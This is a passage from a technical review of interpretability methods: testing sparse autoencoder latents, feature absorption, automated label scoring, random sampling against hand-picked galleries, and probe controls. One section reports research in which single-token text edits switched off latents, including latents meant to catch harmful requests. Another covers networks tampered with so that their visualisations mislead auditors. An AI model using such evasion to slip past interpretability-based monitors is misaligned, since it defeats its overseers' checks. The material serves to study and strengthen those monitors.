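Their tests of a latent for addition provide stronger evidence. The latent fires on the function name "bar" when the function adds its two inputs but not when it multiplies them, although the two programs differ by only one symbol. The researchers then rewrote "bar" so that it only called another function. The latent fired when that other function added but not when it multiplied. A latent that responded to the plus sign, the word "bar" or short functions in general would have failed at least one of these tests.

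This is strong evidence for one label, but getting it required someone with a good idea of what else the latent might be detecting. A large dictionary has far too many latents for researchers to do this for each one by hand.

### Testing on newly written text

Sensitivity is hard to measure partly because a latent may represent something narrower than its label, as Templeton and colleagues point out. If a "dogs" latent doesn't activate on a sentence about poodles, the dictionary might have failed to learn the concept of a dog, or the labeler might have missed that every example was about large dogs.

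In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this difficulty by not using labels. They collect 15 short passages on which a latent fires, including the ten on which it fires most strongly and five sampled from the rest, favoring strong firings. A language model reads these and writes ten new passages with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

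They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels had an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With only ten passages per latent, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 80% and the passages were independent, about 44 would still score 50% or less. But fewer than one would be expected to score 20% or less, so chance can't explain the 23.

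To check whether the language model had simply written bad passages, the researchers mixed the passages that failed to activate a latent with real passages that did activate it and with passages written for other latents. Raters who didn't know which was which judged 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They judged only one of the 62 failed passages unrelated. The raters included at least one of the researchers, but the blinding makes this less of a concern.

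By this measure, about 6% of the well-labelled latents have poor sensitivity, which is encouraging for galleries if it holds generally. But the study excluded latents that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. These filters removed 79% of the latents in dictionaries of this size, and the remaining ones certainly fire more often and are probably simpler. Average sensitivity also fell with dictionary size, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

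### Feature absorption

Some of these failures have a known cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter, a convenient concept because anyone can check the right answer for every token.

Latent 6510 in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe on the same layer detects the S. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead.

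The training penalty causes this. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for the word "short". The activation for "short" is then $s+t$. A dictionary with one latent for each direction has to use both at a value of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the second latent has the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the dictionary with the smaller penalty, in which the S latent does not activate on "short". The combined direction causes no errors elsewhere because "short" always starts with S.

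Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, since the latent for the specific concept absorbs part of the general one. They reproduced it with four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present 5% of the time, occur only alongside another, present 25% of the time. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever both were present. It therefore missed a fifth of its feature's occurrences, but a gallery of its firings would not show this, because every firing was still correct.

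The researchers also checked whether the model gets its information about the S in "short" from latent 1085. Removing this latent damaged the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the network does represent and use the fact that "short" starts with S, and the problem is how the dictionary divides up that information.

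Bricken and colleagues defended their Arabic-script latent by attributing its misses to other latents. The removal experiment can test such a defence, and for "short" the defence was correct. This supports the claim that the dictionary contains the information, but the label on latent 6510 would have to change from "starts with S" to "starts with S, except for certain words". Identifying those words would require searching through tokens that start with S.

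Absorption differs from cases where a concept splits into recognisable parts. For example, the same family of dictionaries has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". A person could easily find both and use them together.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure probably understates how common it is, because it counts only cases in which the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. But the evidence comes from spelling, where a general feature is present in every occurrence of thousands of specific words. It is harder to establish how often absorption affects concepts such as deception, because no one has a complete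 list of their occurrences.

### Latents near the cutoff

Other latents fail because they only just qualified as active. A TopK sparse autoencoder has no sparsity penalty of the kind described earlier. It gives every latent a score, keeps the *k* highest and sets the rest to zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They varied *k* and the size of the dictionary separately, using a layer of GPT-2. These are the averages for what they call rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations:

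| *k* | Share still active on a paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

The size of the dictionary made little difference to reliability, but latents became less reliable as *k*, the number that can be active at once, rose. The extra places go to latents with similar scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, just inside the cutoff, fell to 155th when the text was paraphrased. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have chosen the least reliable dictionary.

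Training the dictionary to keep the same latents ranked highly on paraphrases raised the share of rare latents that persisted on new texts from 46.7% to 55.5%, but nearly half still dropped out. This training helped slightly in a Qwen model, where the rare latents were already about 93% reliable, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B.

These findings partly conflict with the others. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity rose slightly with the number of active latents, and Chanin and colleagues found that absorption was less common when more were active. Differences between the tests could explain this. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each whole text before applying the dictionary, and a paraphrase may remove the word a latent responds to. The latents they call "rare" are also common by other standards. Their averages would have left out the dashboard latent, because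 it fires on only 0.003% of tokens. The effect of *k* on ordinary gallery entries will remain uncertain until someone runs both tests on the same latents.

### Displays that can be made to mislead

The examples so far have been genuine but incomplete. Image researchers also use feature visualisations, which are pictures optimised from scratch to activate a unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which these pictures are unrelated to what a unit normally detects.

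They started with a unit in InceptionV1 that detects feathers and wired in a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from optimised pictures. The altered unit still passes on the signal for feathers when the input is a photograph, but it passes on the signal for doughnuts when the input is an optimised picture, so its visualisation shows a doughnut. They used a similar trick to make a visualisation show the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

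Someone would have to tamper with the network to do this, so it is mainly a concern for auditors who examine another company's model. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an ordinary InceptionV1 too. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation and a photograph of the same class produced activations no more similar than those of two photographs from different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. They tested only visualisations for the final layer, where each unit's class is known.

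Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest values, and where it reaches them, guarantees almost nothing about its other values. For example, one unit might respond at 10 to dashboards and at 0 to everything else, while another also responds at 9 to ovens. Both have the same maximum and minimum, so they can have the same visualisation. Visualisations may still be a good guide in practice, because the proof is only about what they can guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore but not to confirm, and always combining them with other evidence, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors. Adding ordinary photographs is not a complete safeguard, because others have shown that displays of photographs can be manipulated too.

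An attacker can change which of a language model's latents are active by editing the text, without altering the network. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single-token changes to short texts that would do this. In the setting they report most fully, one such change left only about 20–30% of the original latents active. Their attempts to switch off particular latents succeeded about 90% of the time. They also switched off clearly labelled latents from Neuronpedia on passages that normally activate them strongly.

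The changes barely affected linear probes on the model's raw activations. The miss rate of a probe for harmful requests, for example, rose by at most 2.3 percentage points after the attack. Li and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is fragile even where the model's own representation is stable. The comparison favours the probes, though, because the attack was designed to change the latents. An attack designed to change a probe's output might also have succeeded.

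Ordinary changes in wording had less effect. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the active latents but didn't switch off any of the strongly active ones the researchers were tracking. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the latents furthest above the cutoff rarely become inactive. Newly written text and paraphrases are therefore a reasonable test of a latent's label if nobody is trying to evade the latent. A latent meant to catch harmful requests also has to be tested on text written to evade it.

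## Hand-picked features and random samples

Researchers learn little about the rest of a dictionary by testing one latent, however carefully. Suppose a dictionary has a million latents and people can make sense of only 1% of them. Researchers could still fill a gallery of 50 from the 10,000 clear latents. If 90% were clear, the gallery could contain the same 50 entries. From the gallery alone, a reader can conclude only that at least 50 of the million latents, or 0.005%, are clear.

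In the dictionary where 1% of latents are clear, a random sample of 50 would probably include no clear ones. In the dictionary where 90% are clear, about 45 of the 50 would be clear, and the chance of all 50 being clear would be 0.9⁵⁰, or roughly 0.5%. So a display of 50 clear latents was almost certainly hand-picked, even if the dictionary is excellent.

The number of latents researchers looked through is more informative than the gallery. To find 50 clear latents by sampling at random, a researcher would need to view about 5,000 in the first dictionary but only about 56 in the second.

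### What a random sample can establish

Suppose raters judge 200 randomly chosen latents and find 140 clear. The best estimate for the whole dictionary is then 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 64% to 76%. If the raters had found none clear, the true share would probably be below 1.5%, since a higher share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so a sample of 200 is about as informative for 34 million latents as for 100,000.

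These ranges account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the raters. If raters wrongly call 10% of unclear latents clear, a dictionary in which 1% are clear will seem to have about 11%. Researchers can estimate this error by mixing in sham entries whose passages come from several unrelated latents.

The percentage also applies only to latents that could have been sampled. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. If 70% of the live ones were clear, they would make up about 25% of the whole dictionary. Either figure can be useful, but readers need to know which one the researchers report.

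Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the text used to test it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran ten million tokens of web text through dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the dictionaries' training data, those figures fell to 1% and 15%. A rule that excludes latents firing 200 times or fewer would remove twice as many with the first text as with the second.

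Excluding latents by how often they fire can also change the result, because common and rare latents may not be equally interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The researchers sampled 150 latents from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, and 141 passed a further screen. Of these, 61 (43%) met the weaker of the study's two criteria for being interpretable, compared with about seven expected by chance. The 43% applies only to latents in that frequency range, not to the whole dictionary. An earlier comparison in the same project used latents that fire more often, and almost none were clearly interpretable.

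### Choosing eight latents out of 8,192

A study of aircraft photographs shows how a selection can work in practice. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a network to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and then trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents on its activations for patches of the images. Sharma chose latents for closer study in three steps:

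1. Rank all the latents by their average activation on the 50 patches that activate them most.
2. Keep the top 100 and look at their patches.
3. Choose eight that look interpretable and cover a range of aircraft parts, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings.

Sharma then tested each of the eight on its 50 patches. Blurring a patch and its neighbours changed the network's prediction 22% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same image. Removing the latent had much less effect. Even when Sharma removed it from the whole image, the score for the correct aircraft fell by only 0.098 on average, and the prediction never changed. Removing a random latent did almost nothing, but that is a weak comparison because a random latent may not be active on the image.

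Sharma chose the eight for their appearance, not their effect on predictions, so the results don't come from keeping only the latents that worked. The results are good evidence that these latents respond to parts of the image that the network relies on. They don't show that interpretable latents matter more than others, since Sharma didn't test any of the unclear latents among the 100. They also don't show how common interpretable latents are, since the 100 are only the 1.2% of the dictionary with the strongest activations. Sharma acknowledges that the eight may not be representative and that even they are imperfect. A latent for landing gear, for example, also fires on engines.

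Researchers studying a special group of latents can score a random group alongside it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the 100 latents whose removal does the most damage with 100 randomly chosen active latents.

### Scoring labels automatically

People can't rate millions of latents, so researchers usually rely on autointerp scores, which measure how well a language model can use a latent's label to predict where the latent fires.

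*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called simulation for scoring GPT-4's labels of neurons. A language model uses only the label to predict the neuron's activation at every token in a set of passages, some that strongly activate the neuron and some chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

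Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues developed tests that take less. In detection, a language model reads the label and some whole passages, then judges whether the latent fires anywhere in each. Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind both methods, gives numbers that can be used for a worked example. For detection, the group took five passages from each tenth of a latent's activation range, or 50 in all, and added 20 random passages on which the latent didn't fire. Suppose the language model recognises 40 of the 50 and correctly rejects 18 of the 20. Its balanced accuracy is

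$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{40}{50}+\tfrac{18}{20}\right)=\tfrac12(0.80+0.90)=0.85.$$

Ordinary accuracy would be 58 out of 70, or 83%. But a model that always answered yes would score 71% on that measure and only 50% on balanced accuracy.

Paulo and colleagues report median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection on a Gemma dictionary, using their main prompt. When they assigned labels to latents at random, the median was 0.51 on both tests. The labels clearly contain information about where the latents fire, but the tests have several weaknesses.

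### Easy negatives and broad labels

The random passages used in detection are easy to reject, and there are only 20 of them. Even if the language model correctly rejected all 20, its false-alarm rate on such passages might still be as high as about 14%.

An example from Bills and colleagues' work, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) takes up, is a neuron that fires on "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every "stop" is too broad, but it scores well because the random passages hardly ever contain the word. This label has perfect specificity, since the neuron fires only on "stop", but low sensitivity, since the neuron ignores most occurrences of it. (Papers on automated scoring treat the label as a detector of the neuron, so they call the first of these recall and the second precision.)

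Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in a million tokens, and a neuron fires only on the 20 occurrences that follow "don't" or "can't", equally strongly each time. A simulator that predicts the neuron fires on every "stop" scores √0.2, or about 0.45, over the full million tokens. On a small test set where every "stop" happens to follow "don't" or "can't", it scores 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that such failures become more severe in larger dictionaries, where latents are more specific.

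Harder negative examples can show that a label is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes negatives on which the latent is silent but another latent with a similar direction fires. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a related test. A language model is given one latent's label and two passages, one that activates only that latent and one that activates only a similar latent, and must choose the passage that matches the label. If the label fits both latents equally well, the model will choose correctly only about half the time.

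McCann has not run this test, but did examine 722 labels that researchers had written by hand for latents in two models. Only 235 of the labels were different, and 101 latents shared the label "plural nouns". Notes beside some of these labels recorded differences that the label left out, such as firing in algebra or in scientific text. However, the counts overstate the problem, because the 101 latents came from many layers and two models, and several layers may well represent plural nouns. The 722 latents also weren't a random sample, and McCann notes that many of the Gemma ones came from the same conceptual area.

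### Labels written from the strongest examples

A label can also be too narrow if the language model that writes it is given only the passages with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that activated most strongly on passages about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label written from those passages scored 0.74 on detection. When the language model was given passages from the whole activation range, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the label, which then scored 0.93.

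Labels written from the whole range of activations scored higher on average, but not for every latent. One exception was a latent whose strongest passages were about food, often leftovers. The label based on those passages scored 0.89, while the label based on the whole range vaguely described grammar and scored 0.54. The whole-range labels' average advantage would disappear if researchers tested labels only on strong activations, because a narrow label would then fit every firing in the test.

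### How far to trust the scores

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) investigated whether a high fuzzing score requires the label. In stored tests of 500 GPT-2 latents, passages on which the latent fired had an average of 1.9 marked tokens, while the others had 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that was given the number of marks in the non-firing passages and answered yes whenever a passage had a different number. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the labels or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read both.

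The language models don't seem to have used this clue. When Chen removed it and reran one of them, its average score barely changed. So the published scores may be sound, and Chen doesn't claim that the published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong. But a high score isn't good evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label does better on the same test. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best such rule alongside the language model's.

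Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents several times, using different passages from the same collection of text, and compared the ten highest-scoring latents each time. For simulation, detection and a third scoring method, the lists overlapped about as much as random lists would. Two random lists of ten from 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average. The average score for all the latents was much steadier.

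These results favour random samples over galleries. The average score of a large random sample can be reliable even when the individual scores are noisy. A gallery of the highest-scoring latents partly selects those that scored high by chance, so they will tend to score lower when retested.

It is also unclear which test to prefer. Among Paulo and colleagues' methods, fuzzing correlated best with human ratings (0.69 over 81 labels), but van der Ben and colleagues found it the least reliable when they reworded the labels without changing their meaning. An average score also can't establish that the network learned the features, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

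### Interpretability without labels

A low score may mean the latent is unclear, or only that its label is bad. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) avoid this ambiguity by not using labels. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell passages where it fires from passages where it doesn't, even if they can't describe the difference.

Their test presents five passages. The latent fires on four of them, at similar strengths, and the task is to find the fifth, called the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers took the test themselves for 105 latents from a small language model and averaged 64%, or 78% when the four passages came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents correlated with theirs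 at 0.83.

The true share of uninterpretable latents may be higher than one in seven. The researchers typically saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent, and someone guessing on ten sets will get at least three right about a third of the time. Some latents that the researchers couldn't interpret would therefore have scored 30% or more by chance.

In a variation, the latent fires on all five passages, but more strongly or weakly on one of them. If strong and weak activations occurred in the same kinds of text, accuracy would stay near 20%. Given four passages with some of the strongest activations and one with the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakest 51% of the time. So for at least some latents, the passages in a gallery differ recognisably from those on which the latent fires weakly.

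The definition is less demanding than it sounds because the intruders are also easy negatives. If a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't", a person could pick out the intruder by looking for "stop" without noticing the "don't". A researcher who wants to use a latent to detect deception still has to state what it detects and test that statement. The method is more useful for comparing dictionaries and in fields where short labels are hard to write, as in the Boltz-1 study, which used it for proteins.

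### Raters

Someone who hopes for a particular result may rate generously without meaning to, so raters shouldn't know which answer would support the hypothesis. Paulo and Belrose hid activation strengths and shuffled the latents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the rater didn't know which units were latents and which were neurons. Blinding stops a rater from favouring one group, but the rater may still be lenient with both, so a blinded comparison is more trustworthy than a single rater's estimate of how many latents are clear.

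Comparing two raters shows how much the scores depend on personal judgement. Scores from Paulo and Belrose's two raters correlated at 0.87 on 40 latents, although each rater saw only three to five sets of passages per latent. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading when most answers are no. Suppose two people each say that a latent fires on three out of 100 passages, but agree on only one of them. Their answers match on 96% of the passages, yet the correlation is only 0.31. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training dictionaries, reports both measures for GPT-5-mini, whose answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74.

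Rarer concepts need more raters per example. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that online workers were wrong about 13% of the time when judging whether a picture contained a concept, even for clear ones such as lizards. If 1% of pictures contain the concept and workers make mistakes independently, a picture that one worker labels as containing the concept actually contains it only 6% of the time. This rises to 31% when two workers agree on the label and 75% when three do.

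Oikarinen and colleagues studied 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two networks. Three raters for every picture would be expensive, so they used two and combined their answers with an image model's estimate. They also concentrated on the 90 pictures per neuron that were likely to affect the score most. These included pictures from outside the neuron's top activations, whereas most earlier studies had shown raters only the top examples.

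Adding raters doesn't make up for sampling too few latents. If four raters judge the same 50 latents and agree that 35 are clear, the 95% confidence interval for the share of clear latents is still 57% to 83%. With the same number of ratings, one rater could judge 200 latents, which would narrow the interval to 64% to 76% if 70% were again clear. A second rater could then judge some of the same latents to measure agreement.

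### When hand-picking makes sense

For some purposes, researchers should choose their examples by hand. A clear example helps a newcomer understand what a latent is, and one well-tested example can prove that a kind of feature exists, as the curve detectors did. Random samples also tend to miss rare latents. If 1,000 of a dictionary's million latents relate to deception, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including none of them. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents deception has to search for such latents, and finding even one could matter for safety.

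Some matches will be accidental, so the researcher needs to test the chosen latent on text that played no part in the search. Readers also need to know how the search went:

- how many latents the dictionary has, and how many of them ever fired
- how the researchers ranked or filtered the latents
- how many they looked at, and how many of those seemed clear
- whether they chose the examples before or after testing them

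If researchers go on to claim that most latents are clear, they also need a random sample, with the unclear entries left in.

Sharma's aircraft study provides most of this information, including the size of the dictionary, the ranking rule and the number of latents inspected, but it doesn't report how many of the 100 inspected latents looked interpretable. With that number, a reader could judge how common such latents are among those with the strongest activations, though not in the other 98.8% of the dictionary.

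## What a probe's accuracy measures

Naming a concept before looking for it avoids some of the problems with galleries, but a probe's high accuracy can have several causes. The activations may contain the concept in an easily read form, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training labels. The two classes of examples may differ in some way unrelated to the concept. If the probe uses latents, the researcher may have picked one that scored well by chance among many thousands.

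### Control tasks

A large enough probe with enough training examples can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training it on random labels as well. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. They built the control task like this:

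1. Take every distinct word in the vocabulary and draw one of the 45 tags for it at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Test it on new sentences.

If "dog" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in every sentence. Grammar doesn't predict this, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences.

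Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise. A second task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. There, a probe with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

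When selectivity is as low as 4.5, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the probe memorised the tags or found a simple pattern in the activations. The network may therefore account for more than 4.5 points of the accuracy.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from words being easier to identify there.

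That explanation points to a weakness in the method. The control task is easier in layers where words are easier to identify, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on GPT-2 with its trained weights and again with random ones. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that uses no separate classifier and instead trains vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

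| Method | Trained GPT-2: real task | Trained GPT-2: control | Random GPT-2: real task | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Larger probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the weights were random, so it can't measure only the probe's own capacity. The two standard checks also give opposite results on how much prompting learns by itself. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, which suggests it learns the most, but on the random model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests it learns the least. Selectivity is therefore safest for choosing between probes on the same activations. A difference in selectivity between two layers or networks may only reflect how easily a probe can identify words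 in each.

### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as measuring how much information the activations $R$ contain about a property $T$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on this amount:

$$I(T;R)\;\ge\;H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before looking at the activations, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average error, both in bits. For parts of speech in English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word, and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. The activations therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about a word's part of speech. A better probe can only bring this bound closer to the true value, so researchers should use the best one they can train. Pimentel and colleagues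 see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since people also learn words by memorising them.

They then question probing itself. If every sentence produces different activations, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A random network's activations would contain just as much if they also differed for every sentence. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT.

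Pimentel and colleagues compare the activations with a simpler source of information, such as fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, a probe on fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT had an advantage in only five of the eleven languages they tested, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. In theory this can't happen, because the activations determine the word. In practice it does, because probes have limited training data and some forms of the same information are easier to learn from. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but don't define a measure of this. Using the same framework, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the labels and randomising the activations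 are equivalent controls.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do offer a measure of ease. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block without any help from a probe, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label when there are $K$ possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has every label. The total number of bits is

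$$L=|B_1|\log_2 K+\sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(y_j\mid x_j)},$$

where $B_1$ to $B_S$ are the blocks, $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first one, and $q_b(y_j\mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_b$ gives to the correct label of example $j$. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one to which it gives 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. A clear pattern makes the total short, because the probe learns it early and most of the labels become cheap.

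Voita and Titov used this on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, with a large probe that has low selectivity:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real task | Accuracy: control | Kilobits: real task | Kilobits: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity is negative, yet the real tags still take fewer bits. A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly, gave similar results. The conclusions held across ten probe sizes and designs, so researchers don't have to search for a selective probe first.

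*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) uses a related Bayesian measure called the evidence. It is the probability that a type of probe gives to the real labels before training, averaged over all the settings its weights might take. Ten examples with two possible labels each can be labelled in 1,024 ways. A flexible probe that could produce any of these labellings with equal probability has an evidence of 1/1,024. A simpler probe that could produce only eight of them, again with equal probability, has an evidence of 1/8 if the real labelling is among the eight and zero if it isn't. The simplest probe that fits the labels therefore scores highest. Immer and colleagues choose the best probe separately for each set of activations and then compare the results. Random representations had sometimes beaten trained ones on ordinary accuracy, but they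 never did on evidence in any of the 28 tasks. FastText did beat BERT on some grammatical tasks.

Easily learned patterns score well on both measures, but the easiest pattern that separates the classes may not be the concept the researcher had in mind.

### Surface baselines

A control task can't detect whether a probe relies on irrelevant differences between the classes. If all the positive examples end in a full stop and the negative ones don't, a probe can separate the real classes by punctuation alone. Random labels don't depend on punctuation, so the probe will do badly on them and appear selective. The right comparison is a surface baseline, which is the best classifier one can build from irrelevant differences such as length, punctuation and topic.

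*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how much this can matter in research on contamination, where a language model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. Some researchers look for contamination by training a probe to separate texts the model has seen from texts it hasn't. In WikiMIA, a common test set for this, the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, so they also cover different events. Braun's baseline, which used only features of the text itself, such as word and character patterns, length and punctuation, separated the two groups with about 86% accuracy. A probe that did equally well on WikiMIA would provide no evidence that the model remembers any of the texts.

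When the two groups came from the same source, the baseline fell to chance, scoring between 49% and 52% on texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public dataset. The earlier probing results that Braun reviews fit this pattern. One activation probe had an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, but only 0.54 and 0.52 on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a random part of a benchmark, so the groups differed only by chance.

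Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can credit the model with too much, because a weak baseline makes any probe look good, even when the baseline includes many features. Braun tested this on simulated data with no contamination, using a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time. The false alarm rate was 3% with 96 baseline features and 99% with 1,200. The larger baseline had more weights to estimate from the same number of examples, so it was less accurate (57% instead of 65%), and the gap that remained looked like memory.

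Braun's alternative compares how accuracy changes from layer to layer with how it changes for two groups of unseen texts. One contaminated model produced a significant result (p = 0.0075), but it was no longer significant (p = 0.0745) once Braun allowed for random error in the comparison. None of the tests found contamination, even in a model that had seen the same questions 50 times. The best solution is to collect classes that a surface baseline can't tell apart, because then there is nothing to subtract.

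### Picking the best of many latents

Sparse probing addresses the worry about memorisation in another way, by limiting a probe to a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced it for neurons in 2023, argued that such a probe has too little capacity to memorise accidental patterns. They looked for over 100 features in seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested the probes on examples kept out of training. They also used the kinds of errors each neuron made to work out what it detects. A neuron that fires on most French text but also on much else may be polysemantic, or it may represent something broader than French. One that fires only on French text but misses most of it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns.

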